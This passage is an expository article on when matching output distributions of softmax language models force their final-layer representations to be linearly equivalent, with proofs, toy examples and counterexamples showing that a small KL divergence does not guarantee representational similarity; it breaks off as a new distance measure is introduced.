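# Closeness in Output Distribution and Similarity of Internal Representations

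## Softmax predictors and what identical outputs determine

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given some text, it computes a series of vectors, called its internal representations, and uses them to compute a probability for every possible next token. Two models can compute the same probabilities but have very different representations. Identifiability is the statistical term for the extent to which a model's output distribution determines its internal quantities.

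If two models have identical outputs, then under a mild condition the final-layer vectors of one are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. This result dates from about 2020. In practice, outputs are usually only nearly identical, and whether the representations must then be similar depends on how closeness is measured. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) was the first systematic study of this case, and *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2026) extended it using a different measure of closeness. The question matters for distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's output distribution, and for the claim that good models all arrive at the same representation.

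### From a context to a probability

A next-token predictor takes a context x, the text so far, and returns a probability distribution over a fixed vocabulary of k tokens. The last step of the computation has a standard form. The network turns x into a vector f(x) with m coordinates, the embedding. (Many writers use "embedding" for the vectors at a model's input. Here it always means the vector just before the output layer.) The output layer holds one vector g(y) of the same length for each token y, the unembedding of that token. The inner product f(x)·g(y) is the token's logit, a raw score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total:

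p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over all k tokens y′.

As a toy example, let m = 2, let the vocabulary have three tokens a, b and c with unembeddings (3, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0), and let some context have the embedding (1, 2). The logits are 5, 3 and 1. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, so the probabilities are about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Token a's logit is 2 higher than token b's, so a is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. Adding a constant to all the logits of a context doesn't change the probabilities, so one can fix the constant by convention. Nielsen and colleagues centre the logits so that they sum to zero over tokens, which here gives 2, 0 and −2.

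Many models have this form. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) lists OpenAI's early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3; BERT, which fills in blanked-out words; contrastive predictive coding, which matches patches of an image to one another; and ordinary supervised classifiers, where class labels take the place of tokens. Some output layers also add a bias, a fixed number for each token, to the logits. These models can be put in the same form by appending a constant 1 to every embedding and each token's bias to its unembedding. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) does this for GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters.

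The theory treats f and g as arbitrary functions. It does not depend on attention heads, depth or the number of parameters, and the dimension m is the only limit on what a model can express. The results therefore concern functions rather than weights. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the function, so no amount of output data can determine the weights uniquely.

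### Log-loss, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Training adjusts a model to give high probability to the tokens that come next in the data. The penalty for one prediction is the log-loss, −log p(y | x), where y is the token that followed x. The cross-entropy is the average log-loss over the data.

Even a perfect predictor has some log-loss, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose that in some context the next token is "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. A predictor that assigns exactly these probabilities has an average log-loss of 0.325 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). One that assigns 0.8 and 0.2 has an average of 0.362 nats. The difference, 0.037 nats, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the predicted one, which is the extra average log-loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true. It is zero when the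 two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric, since swapping them generally changes the value. For a pair of language models, we average the KL divergence between their predictions over contexts.

If the true distribution is the output of some model (f, g) in the family, no model can have a lower cross-entropy than (f, g). As Nielsen and colleagues (2026) show, the KL divergence from (f, g) to a second model (f′, g′) is then the second model's cross-entropy minus the first's. A model whose loss is 0.01 nats above the optimum therefore has a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the truth, and ordinary training lowers the KL divergence by as much as it lowers the loss. If the true distribution lies outside the family, no model in the family reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy, and the gap between a model's loss and that of the best model in the family understates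 the model's divergence from the truth.

### Changes that leave every probability alone

For any invertible m × m matrix A, we can replace every embedding f(x) with A f(x) and every unembedding g(y) with A⁻ᵀ g(y), where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A, without changing any logit. This works because the two changes cancel in the inner product.

In the toy model, let A be the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0.5. It changes the embedding (1, 2) to (2, 1). The inverse transpose of A has diagonal entries 0.5 and 2, so it changes the unembedding of token a from (3, 1) to (1.5, 2). The logit of a was 1×3 + 2×1 = 5 and is still 2×1.5 + 1×2 = 5. The unembeddings of b and c become (0.5, 2) and (0.5, 0), and their logits are still 3 and 1. It is impossible to tell from the model's probabilities alone, in any number of contexts, which version produced them.

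The geometry of the embeddings, however, can change considerably. Suppose a second context has the embedding (2, −1), at a right angle to (1, 2). After the change the two vectors are (2, 1) and (4, −0.5), and their cosine similarity has risen from 0 to about 0.83. A researcher who used cosine similarity to judge which contexts the model represents as similar would call these two unrelated in one model and similar in the other, even though the models behave identically. Lengths and angles in the final layer therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Properties that do not depend on coordinates stay the same, such as whether two differences between vectors are parallel, or whether a flat boundary separates one set of contexts from another.

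Adding one fixed vector v to all the unembeddings also leaves the probabilities unchanged. It moves every logit in context x by the same amount, f(x)·v, and the softmax depends only on differences between logits. With v = (1, −1), the toy logits go from 5, 3 and 1 to 4, 2 and 0. The embeddings cannot be shifted this way, because adding a fixed vector c to every f(x) would move the logit of token y by c·g(y), which differs from token to token.

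Because of the common shift, only differences between unembeddings can be of any consequence. Two models are linearly equivalent when their embeddings differ by an invertible matrix A and their unembedding differences differ by the matching inverse transpose. In symbols, for every context x and every pair of tokens y and y₀:

f(x) = A f′(x) and g(y) − g(y₀) = A⁻ᵀ (g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

Linearly equivalent models always have the same output distribution. The theorem addresses whether the converse holds.

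### The diversity condition

Identical outputs do not always constrain a model's embeddings in every direction of its representation space. If a direction plays no part in the predictions, the embeddings could take any values along it. The diversity condition rules this out by requiring that the embeddings f(x), taken over all contexts x, span the whole m-dimensional space, and that the differences g(y) − g(y₀) between the unembeddings and that of a fixed pivot token y₀ also span it.

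The second half sets a minimum vocabulary size. Spanning m dimensions takes m independent difference vectors, each of which needs its own token in addition to the pivot, so k ≥ m + 1. Language models easily meet this requirement. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, while its representation has 768 dimensions in the smallest version and on the order of a thousand or more in the larger ones. Image classifiers may not meet it, because with ten classes the condition can hold only if the last layer has nine dimensions or fewer.

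Even with enough tokens, the unembeddings may not point in enough directions. Roeder and colleagues argue that in neural networks they almost surely will, because an exact linear dependence among the difference vectors has probability zero if training starts from random weights. The argument is fair, but exact spanning is a weak requirement, since a direction in which the vectors barely vary counts as much as one in which they vary a lot. Roeder and colleagues themselves mention that most of the variation in a learned representation tends to sit in a low-dimensional subspace, with noise in the rest, though this does not affect the exact theorem.

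(Published versions of the condition differ slightly. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) ask for embedding differences f(x) − f(x₀) that span the space, where the 2026 paper asks this of the embeddings themselves. The earlier version excludes any model whose bias sits in an extra coordinate, since a coordinate that always equals 1 vanishes from every difference. The later version is enough for the theorem.)

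### The theorem and its proof

Suppose two models (f, g) and (f′, g′) have the same k tokens and the same dimension m, and the first satisfies the diversity condition. If p(y | x) = p′(y | x) for every context x and every token y, then the two models are linearly equivalent. The proof is short and uses only linear algebra.

Start by taking logarithms of the two equal probabilities:

f(x)·g(y) − log Z(x) = f′(x)·g′(y) − log Z′(x).

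The normalisers Z and Z′ are a nuisance, because nothing is known about how one relates to the other. But they depend only on the context. So write down the same equation for the pivot token y₀ and subtract it, and both normalisers drop out:

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

Each side is now the log-ratio log[p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)], which both models share.

One such equation says little about f(x), which has m unknown coordinates. By the diversity condition, however, there are m tokens whose unembedding differences from the pivot are linearly independent. Make those differences the columns of an m × m matrix L, and make the second model's differences, for the same tokens, the columns of L′. The m equations then become a single one:

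Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x).

The columns of L are independent, so L has an inverse, and

f(x) = A f′(x), with A = L⁻ᵀ L′ᵀ.

A does not depend on x, so the same matrix maps the second model's embedding to the first model's in every context.

The other half of the diversity condition implies that A is invertible. It guarantees that there are m contexts whose embeddings under the first model are linearly independent. The matrix N has these embeddings as its columns, and N′ has the second model's embeddings of the same contexts. Then N = A N′. A product of matrices never has higher rank than either factor, and N has rank m, so A and N′ both have rank m.

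To relate the unembeddings, we substitute f(x) = A f′(x) into the log-ratio equation. This shows that Aᵀ(g(y) − g(y₀)) and g′(y) − g′(y₀) have the same inner product with f′(x) in every context. Since N′ is invertible, the vectors f′(x) span the space, so Aᵀ(g(y) − g(y₀)) = g′(y) − g′(y₀). Multiplying both sides by A⁻ᵀ gives g(y) − g(y₀) = A⁻ᵀ(g′(y) − g′(y₀)), which completes the proof.

In the toy model, with b as the pivot, the log-ratios for tokens a and c are 2 and −2. In the first version, the unembedding differences are (2, 0) and (0, −1), so 2f₁ = 2 and −f₂ = −2, and the only solution is (1, 2). In the second version, the differences are (1, 0) and (0, −2), and the same log-ratios give (2, 1). The matrix A is diagonal with entries 0.5 and 2, the inverse of the matrix that produced the second version from the first.

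The theorem is also a fact about factorising a table. The log-ratios form a table with one row per context and one column per token. This table is the product of a tall, thin matrix (the embeddings) and a short, wide one (the unembedding differences), and under diversity it has rank m. Two factorisations of a rank-m table into factors of width m can differ only by an invertible m × m matrix and its inverse, inserted between the factors. So the outputs determine everything in the final layer except the choice of coordinates.

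Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, prove that if two sets of features differ by an invertible matrix, then a linear predictor fitted to either by maximum likelihood makes the same predictions, assuming the best fit is unique. Interpretability researchers often fit such a predictor, called a linear probe, to test whether a concept is present in a model's representation. If two models have exactly the same outputs, a probe on the final layer will therefore work equally well on both. This is no longer guaranteed if the fitting procedure depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, a probe that may use only a few features can succeed on one model and fail on the other.

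### Where the theorem came from

The result grew out of nonlinear independent component analysis, the problem of recovering hidden source signals from an unknown nonlinear mixture of them. *ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) proves a closely related result for models that give a probability density over a continuous variable x, conditional on another variable y. The score is again an inner product of two learned feature vectors, up to a minus sign. The proof requires a similar condition, that there are m + 1 values of y whose feature differences form an invertible matrix. It also requires the features of x to vary smoothly and without degeneracy. The features of x are then unique up to a matrix and a shift, f(x) = A f′(x) + c, whereas the embeddings in the language-model theorem have no shift. This difference arises because the normaliser in *ICE-BeeM* integrates over x, so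 adding the same vector to the features of every x leaves the distribution unchanged. In a language model the normaliser sums over tokens, so the unembeddings can be shifted in this way instead.

Roeder and colleagues, working at the same time, dropped the smoothness requirement. This extended the result to text, where a context is a string of discrete symbols, and so to the language models of the time. Their proof is roughly the one above. They assumed that both L and L′ are invertible, whereas later statements assume diversity in only one model, since the other inherits it. They also related the unembedding vectors themselves, whereas later statements relate their differences, which cancels the common shift.

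Additional constraints can determine a representation more precisely than linear equivalence does. Lachapelle and colleagues consider infinitely many prediction tasks that share one representation, where each task depends on only a few of its coordinates and training keeps each task's predictor as sparse as the task allows. Under some further assumptions, they prove that the coordinates are unique up to reordering and rescaling. Khemakhem and colleagues get a similar result by changing the model, for instance by forbidding negative features. An ordinary softmax output has no such constraint, so the matrix A remains free.

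The theorem also compares learned representations only with each other. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out that results like that of Roeder and colleagues do not connect these representations to whatever generated the data, whereas identifiability in independent component analysis means recovering the real hidden variables behind the data. Two models could therefore be linearly equivalent even if neither captures the true structure behind the data.

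### What the theorem does not cover

Both models must have the same tokens and the same dimension m. Depth and architecture may differ, as Nielsen and colleagues (2026) point out, so a recurrent network and a transformer are comparable if their last layers have the same width. But models from different developers usually have different vocabularies, and models of different sizes usually have different widths. For different vocabularies, Marconato and colleagues conjecture that some version of the result holds on the tokens both models share, but they leave the proof open.

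The restriction to the last layer is more fundamental, because the proof relies on the final embedding affecting the output only through an inner product. Earlier layers have no such simple link to the output. Applying any invertible function to a middle layer's vectors leaves the outputs unchanged if the next layer first undoes it. So when f can be any function, identical outputs put no linear constraint on anything before the last layer. If the middle layers of different models do resemble one another, the similarity must be explained by the architecture, the data or the training process.

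Roeder and colleagues found some evidence that the last layer is special. They ran about 2,000 sentences through the four public sizes of GPT-2, took the vectors from the last layer and three earlier ones, and measured how strongly each pair of models' vectors correlated after the best linear alignment. The correlations were much stronger for the last layer than for the earlier ones. This is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it, because the four models differ in width and do not have identical outputs.

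### What is left when diversity fails

Marconato and colleagues worked out what happens without assuming the diversity condition or equal dimensions. Their smallest counterexample to the original theorem has m = 2 and three tokens, with unembeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). There are enough tokens, but the differences from the first unembedding, (0, 1) and (0, −1), both lie on the vertical axis. The first coordinate of the embedding adds the same amount to all three logits, and the softmax cancels it. Adding a cosine wave to only that coordinate therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged in every context, but no matrix maps the new embeddings to the old ones.

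The general result considers only the parts of the vectors that affect an inner product. Suppose the representation space has three dimensions, the embeddings occupy the first and second, and the unembedding differences occupy the first and third. Then the context affects the prediction only through the first dimension. Marconato and colleagues define two subspaces, one for embeddings and one for unembedding differences, that contain everything that contributes to the logits, up to a common shift. The two subspaces coincide in simple cases like this one, but not always. They prove that two models have the same output distribution if and only if, after projection onto these subspaces, an invertible linear map relates the models' embeddings and a matching map relates their unembedding differences. The components outside the subspaces are unconstrained. This extended linear equivalence can hold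 between models of different widths, say 768 and 1,024, and it reduces to ordinary linear equivalence when the widths are equal and diversity holds.

The two subspaces have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity. It equals the rank of the table of log-ratios, so it depends only on the output distribution. Any two models with the same output distribution therefore have the same effective complexity, however wide their representations are. For example, if a model with 1,000-dimensional representations had an effective complexity of 400, its outputs would determine 400 dimensions of its final layer, up to a change of coordinates, and nothing about the other 600.

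A well-known observation about language models is that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that such differences between unembeddings are parallel within the relevant subspace exactly when, in every context, the log-ratio of the first pair's probabilities is a fixed multiple of the second pair's. Models with the same outputs therefore either all have this property or all lack it. Nothing guarantees parallelism outside the subspace, yet researchers regularly see it when they plot the full vectors, where large distortions in the unused directions should have hidden it. Marconato and colleagues suggest that diversity may hold in those models, or that training may favour some of the equivalent solutions over others, but they do not decide between the two. If training does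 favour some solutions, real models would be more alike than they need to be to produce the same outputs.

### From equal to nearly equal

All of this assumes that two distributions are exactly equal, in every context and for every token. Marconato and colleagues give an idealised argument that training should make them equal, because two models that can both represent the true distribution of text and both reach the lowest possible loss must both have that distribution. They also list problems with this argument. A fixed m limits which distributions a model can express. A softmax also gives every token, and therefore every string of tokens, a positive probability, but some strings never occur in real text, and no value of m lets a model express a distribution with true zeros. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that their models can approximate any strictly positive conditional density on a bounded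 domain arbitrarily closely if the dimension is large enough, but this does not guarantee an exact match. Training data are also finite and training runs stop early, and Nielsen and colleagues (2026) conclude that independently trained models will almost never match exactly, even on the same data.

Strictly, the theorem applies to no pair of separately trained language models. People who cite it to explain why such models resemble each other assume, without saying so, that nearly equal outputs imply nearly linear equivalence. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) proved this false when closeness is measured by KL divergence, the quantity that training reduces. Their result leaves open which measure of closeness between two output distributions, if any, does limit how far the models' final-layer representations can be from linear equivalence, and how small that measure must be for the limit to be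 informative.

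## Why a small KL divergence does not make representations similar

The usual argument from the exact theorem to real models has two premises and a conclusion:

- If two models have identical outputs and one of them satisfies the diversity condition, the models are linearly equivalent.
- If two models both have a loss close to the optimum, their outputs are nearly identical.
- So two models with near-optimal losses are nearly linearly equivalent.

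The theorem proves the claim about identical outputs. The claim about near-optimal losses is also true if "nearly identical" means that the models' probabilities differ little on average. Suppose each model's loss is within ε nats of the true distribution's loss. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability in terms of KL divergence, then implies that the probabilities the two models give to any set of tokens differ by at most √(2ε) on average over contexts. For ε = 0.01, this is about 0.14. The KL divergence between the two models has no such limit. Suppose a token never occurs in some context, and the first model gives it a probability of 0.01 while the second gives it e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Both models can be within about 0.01 nats of the optimum in that context, yet the KL divergence from the first to the second is about 10 nats.

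Even if the KL divergence between two models is tiny, their representations need not be similar. Extending the theorem from a divergence of zero to small divergences assumes a kind of continuity. For any degree of dissimilarity we are willing to tolerate, there would have to be a threshold such that every pair of models with a KL divergence below it is no more dissimilar than that. A counterexample with only four tokens shows that no such threshold exists.

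### Four tokens on a circle

One example uses two models with two-dimensional representations and four tokens. In the first model, the unembeddings of tokens 1 to 4 all have length ρ and point at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. There are four equally likely contexts, one for each token, and each context's embedding has length 1 and points the same way as its token's unembedding. Each token is therefore the most probable one in its own context, and the predictions become more confident as ρ grows. In the second model, tokens 2 and 3 have swapped directions, and so have their contexts.

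| Token and its context | Direction in the first model | Direction in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0° |
| 2 | 90° | 180° |
| 3 | 180° | 90° |
| 4 | 270° | 270° |

Both models satisfy the diversity condition, so any dissimilarity between them is not due to unused directions in the representation space.

In context 1, the logits of the four tokens are ρ, 0, −ρ and 0 in the first model, and ρ, −ρ, 0 and 0 in the second. The same four numbers appear in both lists, so the softmax divides by the same total, e^ρ + 2 + e^−ρ. The models agree exactly on tokens 1 and 4. They disagree on tokens 2 and 3, whose log-probabilities differ by ρ in opposite directions. Weighting these two differences by the first model's probabilities gives the KL divergence:

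KL = ρ(1 − e^−ρ) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^−ρ).

The other three contexts give the same value, because in each one the models assign the same probabilities to the most probable token and one other, and swap the probabilities of the remaining two. This formula therefore also gives the average over contexts.

At ρ = 3 the first model's probabilities in context 1 are about 0.907, 0.045, 0.002 and 0.045, and the second model's are 0.907, 0.002, 0.045 and 0.045. The KL divergence is 0.129 nats. It falls to 0.015 at ρ = 6 and to 0.00007 at ρ = 12. Someone drawing tokens from the first model at ρ = 12 would need about 40,000 of them before the expected evidence favored that model over the second by 20 to 1.

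The embeddings don't depend on ρ, and no matrix maps one model's embeddings to the other's. In the first model, contexts 1 and 3 have opposite embeddings, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Any matrix sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors, but in the second model the same two contexts have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at a right angle. No matrix combined with a shift works either. In the first model, contexts 1 and 3 have the same midpoint as contexts 2 and 4. A matrix and a shift would preserve this, but in the second model the two midpoints are different.

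Canonical correlation analysis can measure how far the embeddings are from a linear relation. It finds one direction in each model such that the contexts' coordinates along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats the search among directions uncorrelated with those already found, until it has m pairs. The mean canonical correlation is the average of the m correlations. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when the two sets of vectors are linear transformations of each other.

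Along the direction (1, −1), the four contexts have coordinates 1, −1, −1 and 1 in both models, so the correlation is 1. Along (1, 1), they have coordinates 1, 1, −1 and −1 in the first model and 1, −1, 1 and −1 in the second, so the correlation is 0. The mean of the two correlations is 0.5 for every ρ, however close the outputs are.

An interpretability researcher who probed the two models would therefore get different results. In the first model, a straight line separates contexts 1 and 2 from contexts 3 and 4, so a linear probe can classify all four correctly. In the second model, contexts 1 and 2 lie at opposite ends of one diameter of the circle and contexts 3 and 4 at opposite ends of another. No straight line separates these pairs, so the best linear probe classifies only three of the four contexts correctly.

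### Why the divergence is small

KL divergence multiplies each difference in log-probability by the token's probability. In context 1, the two models' log-probabilities for token 2 differ by ρ, which can be as large as we like. But the first model gives token 2 a probability of roughly e^−ρ, so the token's contribution to the divergence, roughly ρe^−ρ, shrinks towards zero as ρ grows.

The embeddings depend on the same differences without the weights. To see this, repeat the proof of the exact theorem for two models whose outputs differ. For each of m tokens, the first model's log-ratio to the pivot token now equals the second model's plus some discrepancy. Stacking the m equations gives

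Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x) + δ(x), and therefore f(x) = A f′(x) + L⁻ᵀ δ(x),

where the vector δ(x) holds the m discrepancies. A token with a probability of one in a billion counts as much in δ(x) as a token with a probability of one half. In the example, with token 1 as the pivot and tokens 2 and 3 as the other two, δ(x) in context 1 is (ρ, −ρ). The matrix L also grows in proportion to ρ, and the two effects cancel. The last term, L⁻ᵀ δ(x), is (0.5, 1.5) for every ρ, which makes it longer than the embedding itself.

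At ρ = 12, the first model makes token 2 about 163,000 times as probable as token 3 in context 1, and the second model reverses this ratio. But the two tokens together have a probability of only about six in a million. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) explain more generally that a change confined to events of near-zero probability can rearrange the representation while barely increasing the KL divergence. A distance that compares logits without weighting them does reflect the swap, and in the example it grows in proportion to ρ.

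Both models change as ρ grows, which limits what the example refutes. Suppose instead that one model is fixed, there are finitely many contexts, and a second model's KL divergence from the fixed one shrinks to zero. The second model's probabilities, including the smallest, then converge to the fixed model's, and so do its log-ratios. Its representations therefore approach linear equivalence with the fixed model's. But how small the divergence must be depends on how small the fixed model's probabilities are. If the fixed model is the first model at ρ = 12, a divergence of 0.00007 nats is still too large to rule out the swap. At ρ = 18, even 0.0000003 nats is too large. So the divergence alone isn't enough to tell whether two models have similar representations.

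### The general theorem

Nielsen and colleagues (2025) prove that pairs like this exist for every representation dimension m of at least 2 and every vocabulary of at least m + 1 tokens, the smallest size that diversity permits. They consider two models that meet four conditions:

1. All unembeddings in both models have the same length ρ.
2. In each model, every context's embedding is closer in angle to one token's unembedding than to any other's, and this smallest angle is below 90 degrees.
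3. Each context's embedding has the same length in both models.
4. Each context has the same closest token in both models, at the same angle.

The conditions fix how each context relates to its most probable token but don't restrict how the other tokens are arranged around it, so the representations can differ.

The proof that the KL divergence goes to zero as ρ grows works one context at a time. Each token's logit is the length of the embedding, times ρ, times the cosine of the angle between the embedding and the token's vector. The closest token has the largest cosine, so its lead over every other token grows in proportion to ρ. Its probability therefore tends to 1 in both models, and its contribution to the KL divergence tends to zero. For any other token, the two models' log-probabilities differ by at most a constant times ρ, because cosines lie between −1 and 1. The token's probability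 falls exponentially in ρ, which outweighs this linear growth, so its contribution also tends to zero.

(With finitely many contexts, the average then vanishes as well. With infinitely many, there is a further requirement, which is that contexts where two tokens almost tie must be rare enough. In such a context one model may split its probability between two neighbouring tokens that the other model has placed far apart, and the divergence there keeps growing until ρ is large enough to break the tie.)

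Nielsen and colleagues then construct two models that meet the conditions but are not linearly related. When there are at least m + 2 tokens, they place the first m along the coordinate axes in the first model, and two more in the directions opposite to the first and second axes. In the second model, they swap these two tokens and rotate their contexts to follow them, as in the four-token example.

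Their proof that no linear map exists uses contexts near the boundary between two tokens, one that stays where it was in the second model and one that moves. Two sequences of contexts, one on each token's side, have embeddings in the first model that approach the same boundary point. In the second model, the sequence for the token that stays still approaches that point, while the other approaches a point 90 degrees away. Any map from the first model's embeddings to the second's must therefore be discontinuous at the boundary, so it can't be linear, because every linear map is continuous. With exactly m + 1 tokens, only one token is opposite an axis, and moving it to a different axis has the same effect.

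Strictly, this proves that the embeddings are not linearly related, which is weaker than proving that they are far from it. But the embeddings stay fixed as ρ grows, so whatever dissimilarity a pair has at the start, it keeps. Nielsen and colleagues measured it in simulated models with two-dimensional representations. They spaced the unembeddings evenly around a circle and sampled embeddings so that each was closest to its own token. For the second model, they rearranged the tokens together with their contexts. They then increased ρ:

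| Unembedding length ρ | KL divergence (nats) | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The KL divergence falls by a factor of almost 9,000, while the mean canonical correlation stays near 0.001, about as low as it can be. The divergence falls more slowly here than in the four-token example, probably because the sampled embeddings don't point straight at their tokens. Some lie close to a neighbouring token, so the prediction becomes confident only at a larger ρ.

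The correlation can fall below 0.5 because more tokens can be rearranged in more ways. With four tokens on a circle, every rearrangement leaves at least one direction perfectly correlated. Five tokens spaced 72 degrees apart can be rearranged by doubling every angle, so that the token at 72 degrees moves to 144, the one at 144 moves to 288, and so on. If each of five equally likely contexts points straight at its token, both canonical correlations are then exactly zero, but at ρ = 12 the KL divergence between the two models is still only about 0.007 nats.

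### Two models with near-optimal loss

The theorem developed from a NeurIPS 2024 workshop paper, *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability* (Nielsen, Gresele and Dittadi, 2024), which raised two difficulties with using the exact theorem to explain why trained models resemble each other. The first is that models rarely have exactly equal likelihoods. The paper addressed this by describing how far two models' representations deviate from a linear relation in terms of differences in log-likelihood. The second is that two models with similar, near-optimal losses can have very different representations, which the paper attributed to "an underappreciated difference between loss and likelihood". The loss on a training example depends only on the probability of the token that occurred, while the exact theorem also depends on the probabilities of every other token.

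Nielsen and colleagues (2025) derived the second difficulty as a corollary of their theorem. When each input in a dataset has only one correct label, as in most image classification, the true distribution has no uncertainty, so a model's cross-entropy equals its KL divergence from the data. If two models meet the four conditions and the closest token to each input is the correct label, both losses tend to zero as ρ grows, but the representations remain as dissimilar as before.

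In the four-token example, suppose that token 1 always follows context 1, token 2 always follows context 2, and so on. Both models then have the same loss at every ρ, exactly 2 log(1 + e^−ρ), which is 0.097 nats at ρ = 3, 0.005 at ρ = 6 and 0.00001 at ρ = 12. The KL divergence between the two models is larger than the loss by a factor of roughly ρ/2, but it also tends to zero as ρ grows.

A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so no model reaches zero loss on data with one label per input. The family therefore has no optimal model for the others to resemble, and two models can keep getting closer to zero loss without their representations becoming more similar. Text often meets the one-label condition, since a long enough passage usually occurs only once in a training corpus and so has only one recorded next token. However, a language model trained on a very large corpus doesn't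 memorise most of it, and its loss stays well above zero. The corollary therefore applies more directly to image classifiers than to language models.

### Does uncertainty in text prevent this?

The theorem relies on predictions that become almost certain, but Nielsen and colleagues (2025) argue that the dissimilarity can arise whenever most of the possible outputs have negligible probability. A classifier may assign substantial probability to both "cat" and "dog" but almost none to "spaceship" or "chair". The problem can therefore also affect language models, because even when the next token is hard to predict, there are often only a few plausible options.

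A small change to the four-token example supports this reply. Suppose each token is replaced with two interchangeable tokens that have the same unembedding. In each context, the two most probable tokens then each have a probability just under one half, so even a perfect predictor would have a loss of at least log 2, or 0.69 nats. Every probability in both models is halved, but there are twice as many tokens, so the KL divergence is unchanged and still falls to 0.00007 nats at ρ = 12. The embeddings are also unchanged. The example needs some tokens to be very improbable in each context, but there can still be a great deal of uncertainty about the others.

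A language model must give most tokens a low probability in any context. Probabilities sum to 1, so at most 1,000 tokens, about 2 per cent of GPT-2's vocabulary, can have a probability above 0.001. The vectors in the example are not unrealistically long either. If the best token in a context has a probability of one half and another has a probability of one in a million, their logits differ by about 13. In the example, the best token and the runners-up differ by 12 at ρ = 12.

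A high-dimensional representation also depends more on improbable tokens than a two-dimensional one does. Suppose a model has 1,000-dimensional representations, and in some context 100 tokens have 99.9 per cent of the probability. If we know the unembeddings, the log-ratios of those tokens' probabilities determine at most 99 coordinates of the context's embedding, since each token other than the pivot supplies one equation. The remaining 901 or more coordinates affect only the other tokens' total probability and how it is distributed among them. Two models could therefore agree closely on the 100 plausible tokens but have embeddings that differ greatly in those other directions, and the difference would add almost nothing to the KL divergence.

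However, the objection is partly right, because plausible alternatives do constrain the representation. At ρ = 3, the first model in the four-token example gives token 2 a probability of 4.5 per cent in context 1. If token 2 does occur there that often, the second model, which gives it 0.2 per cent, has a higher loss. The swap then adds 0.129 nats to the loss on average, enough that training would tend to remove it. Training on text with many plausible continuations therefore rules out more rearrangements than training on text with few.

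### Constructed models and trained models

The theorem proves that dissimilar pairs exist, but the proof doesn't show how often training would produce one. Nielsen and colleagues constructed these pairs from functions f and g chosen for the purpose. A training algorithm starts from small random weights and changes them gradually, rather than picking at random from all the models with a given loss, and it may find some functions much more easily than others. Nearly all the models reached in practice may lie in a small region where a small KL divergence does go with similar representations.

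The theorem doesn't exclude this, but it means such a regularity would need its own explanation. When Nielsen and colleagues (2026) retrained an image classifier from different random starting points, they found groups of images in a different order around the centre, much as in their construction. But they also acknowledge that other researchers have observed linear similarity between models trained with cross-entropy, and suggest that additional factors, such as the learning dynamics early in training, may produce it. If they are right, two models trained in different ways could reach the same loss and differ much more than two runs of the same procedure.

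## Two distances between output distributions that do limit dissimilarity

The swap in the four-token example produces only a small KL divergence because KL multiplies each difference in log-probability by the token's probability. Two other distances leave out these weights. The log-likelihood variance distance, from 2025, divides log-probabilities by how much they vary before comparing them. The logit distance, from 2026, compares the centred logits as they are. Theorems for both distances limit how dissimilar two models' final layers can be.

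### An error made only of log-probabilities

For two models with different outputs, the proof of the exact theorem leaves an error term, built from the discrepancies between the models' log-ratios. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) rescale the log-ratios before comparing them. For each token y, let s(y) be the standard deviation, over contexts, of the first model's log-ratio log[p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)], and let s′(y) be the same quantity for the second model. The rescaled discrepancy is

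e_y(x) = log[p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] / s(y) − log[p′(y | x) / p′(y₀ | x)] / s′(y).

Now take m tokens whose unembedding differences from the pivot form the invertible matrix L, as in the exact proof. Let D be the diagonal matrix of their standard deviations s(y), and let D′ be the same for the second model. The vector Lᵀ f(x) contains the first model's log-ratios, so stacking the m equations gives

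D⁻¹ Lᵀ f(x) = D′⁻¹ L′ᵀ f′(x) + e(x).

Solving for the embedding gives the lemma:

f(x) = Ã f′(x) + L⁻ᵀ D e(x), with Ã = L⁻ᵀ D D′⁻¹ L′ᵀ.

So one model's embedding is a linear map of the other's plus an error. The only part of the error that varies across contexts is e(x), which depends only on output probabilities. If the two models have the same outputs, e(x) is zero and D equals D′, which gives the exact theorem again. If e(x) is nonzero but the same in every context, the embeddings still differ only by a matrix and a fixed shift. The variation of e(x) across contexts therefore matters, rather than its size.

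### The log-likelihood variance distance

The distance is the largest of four terms:

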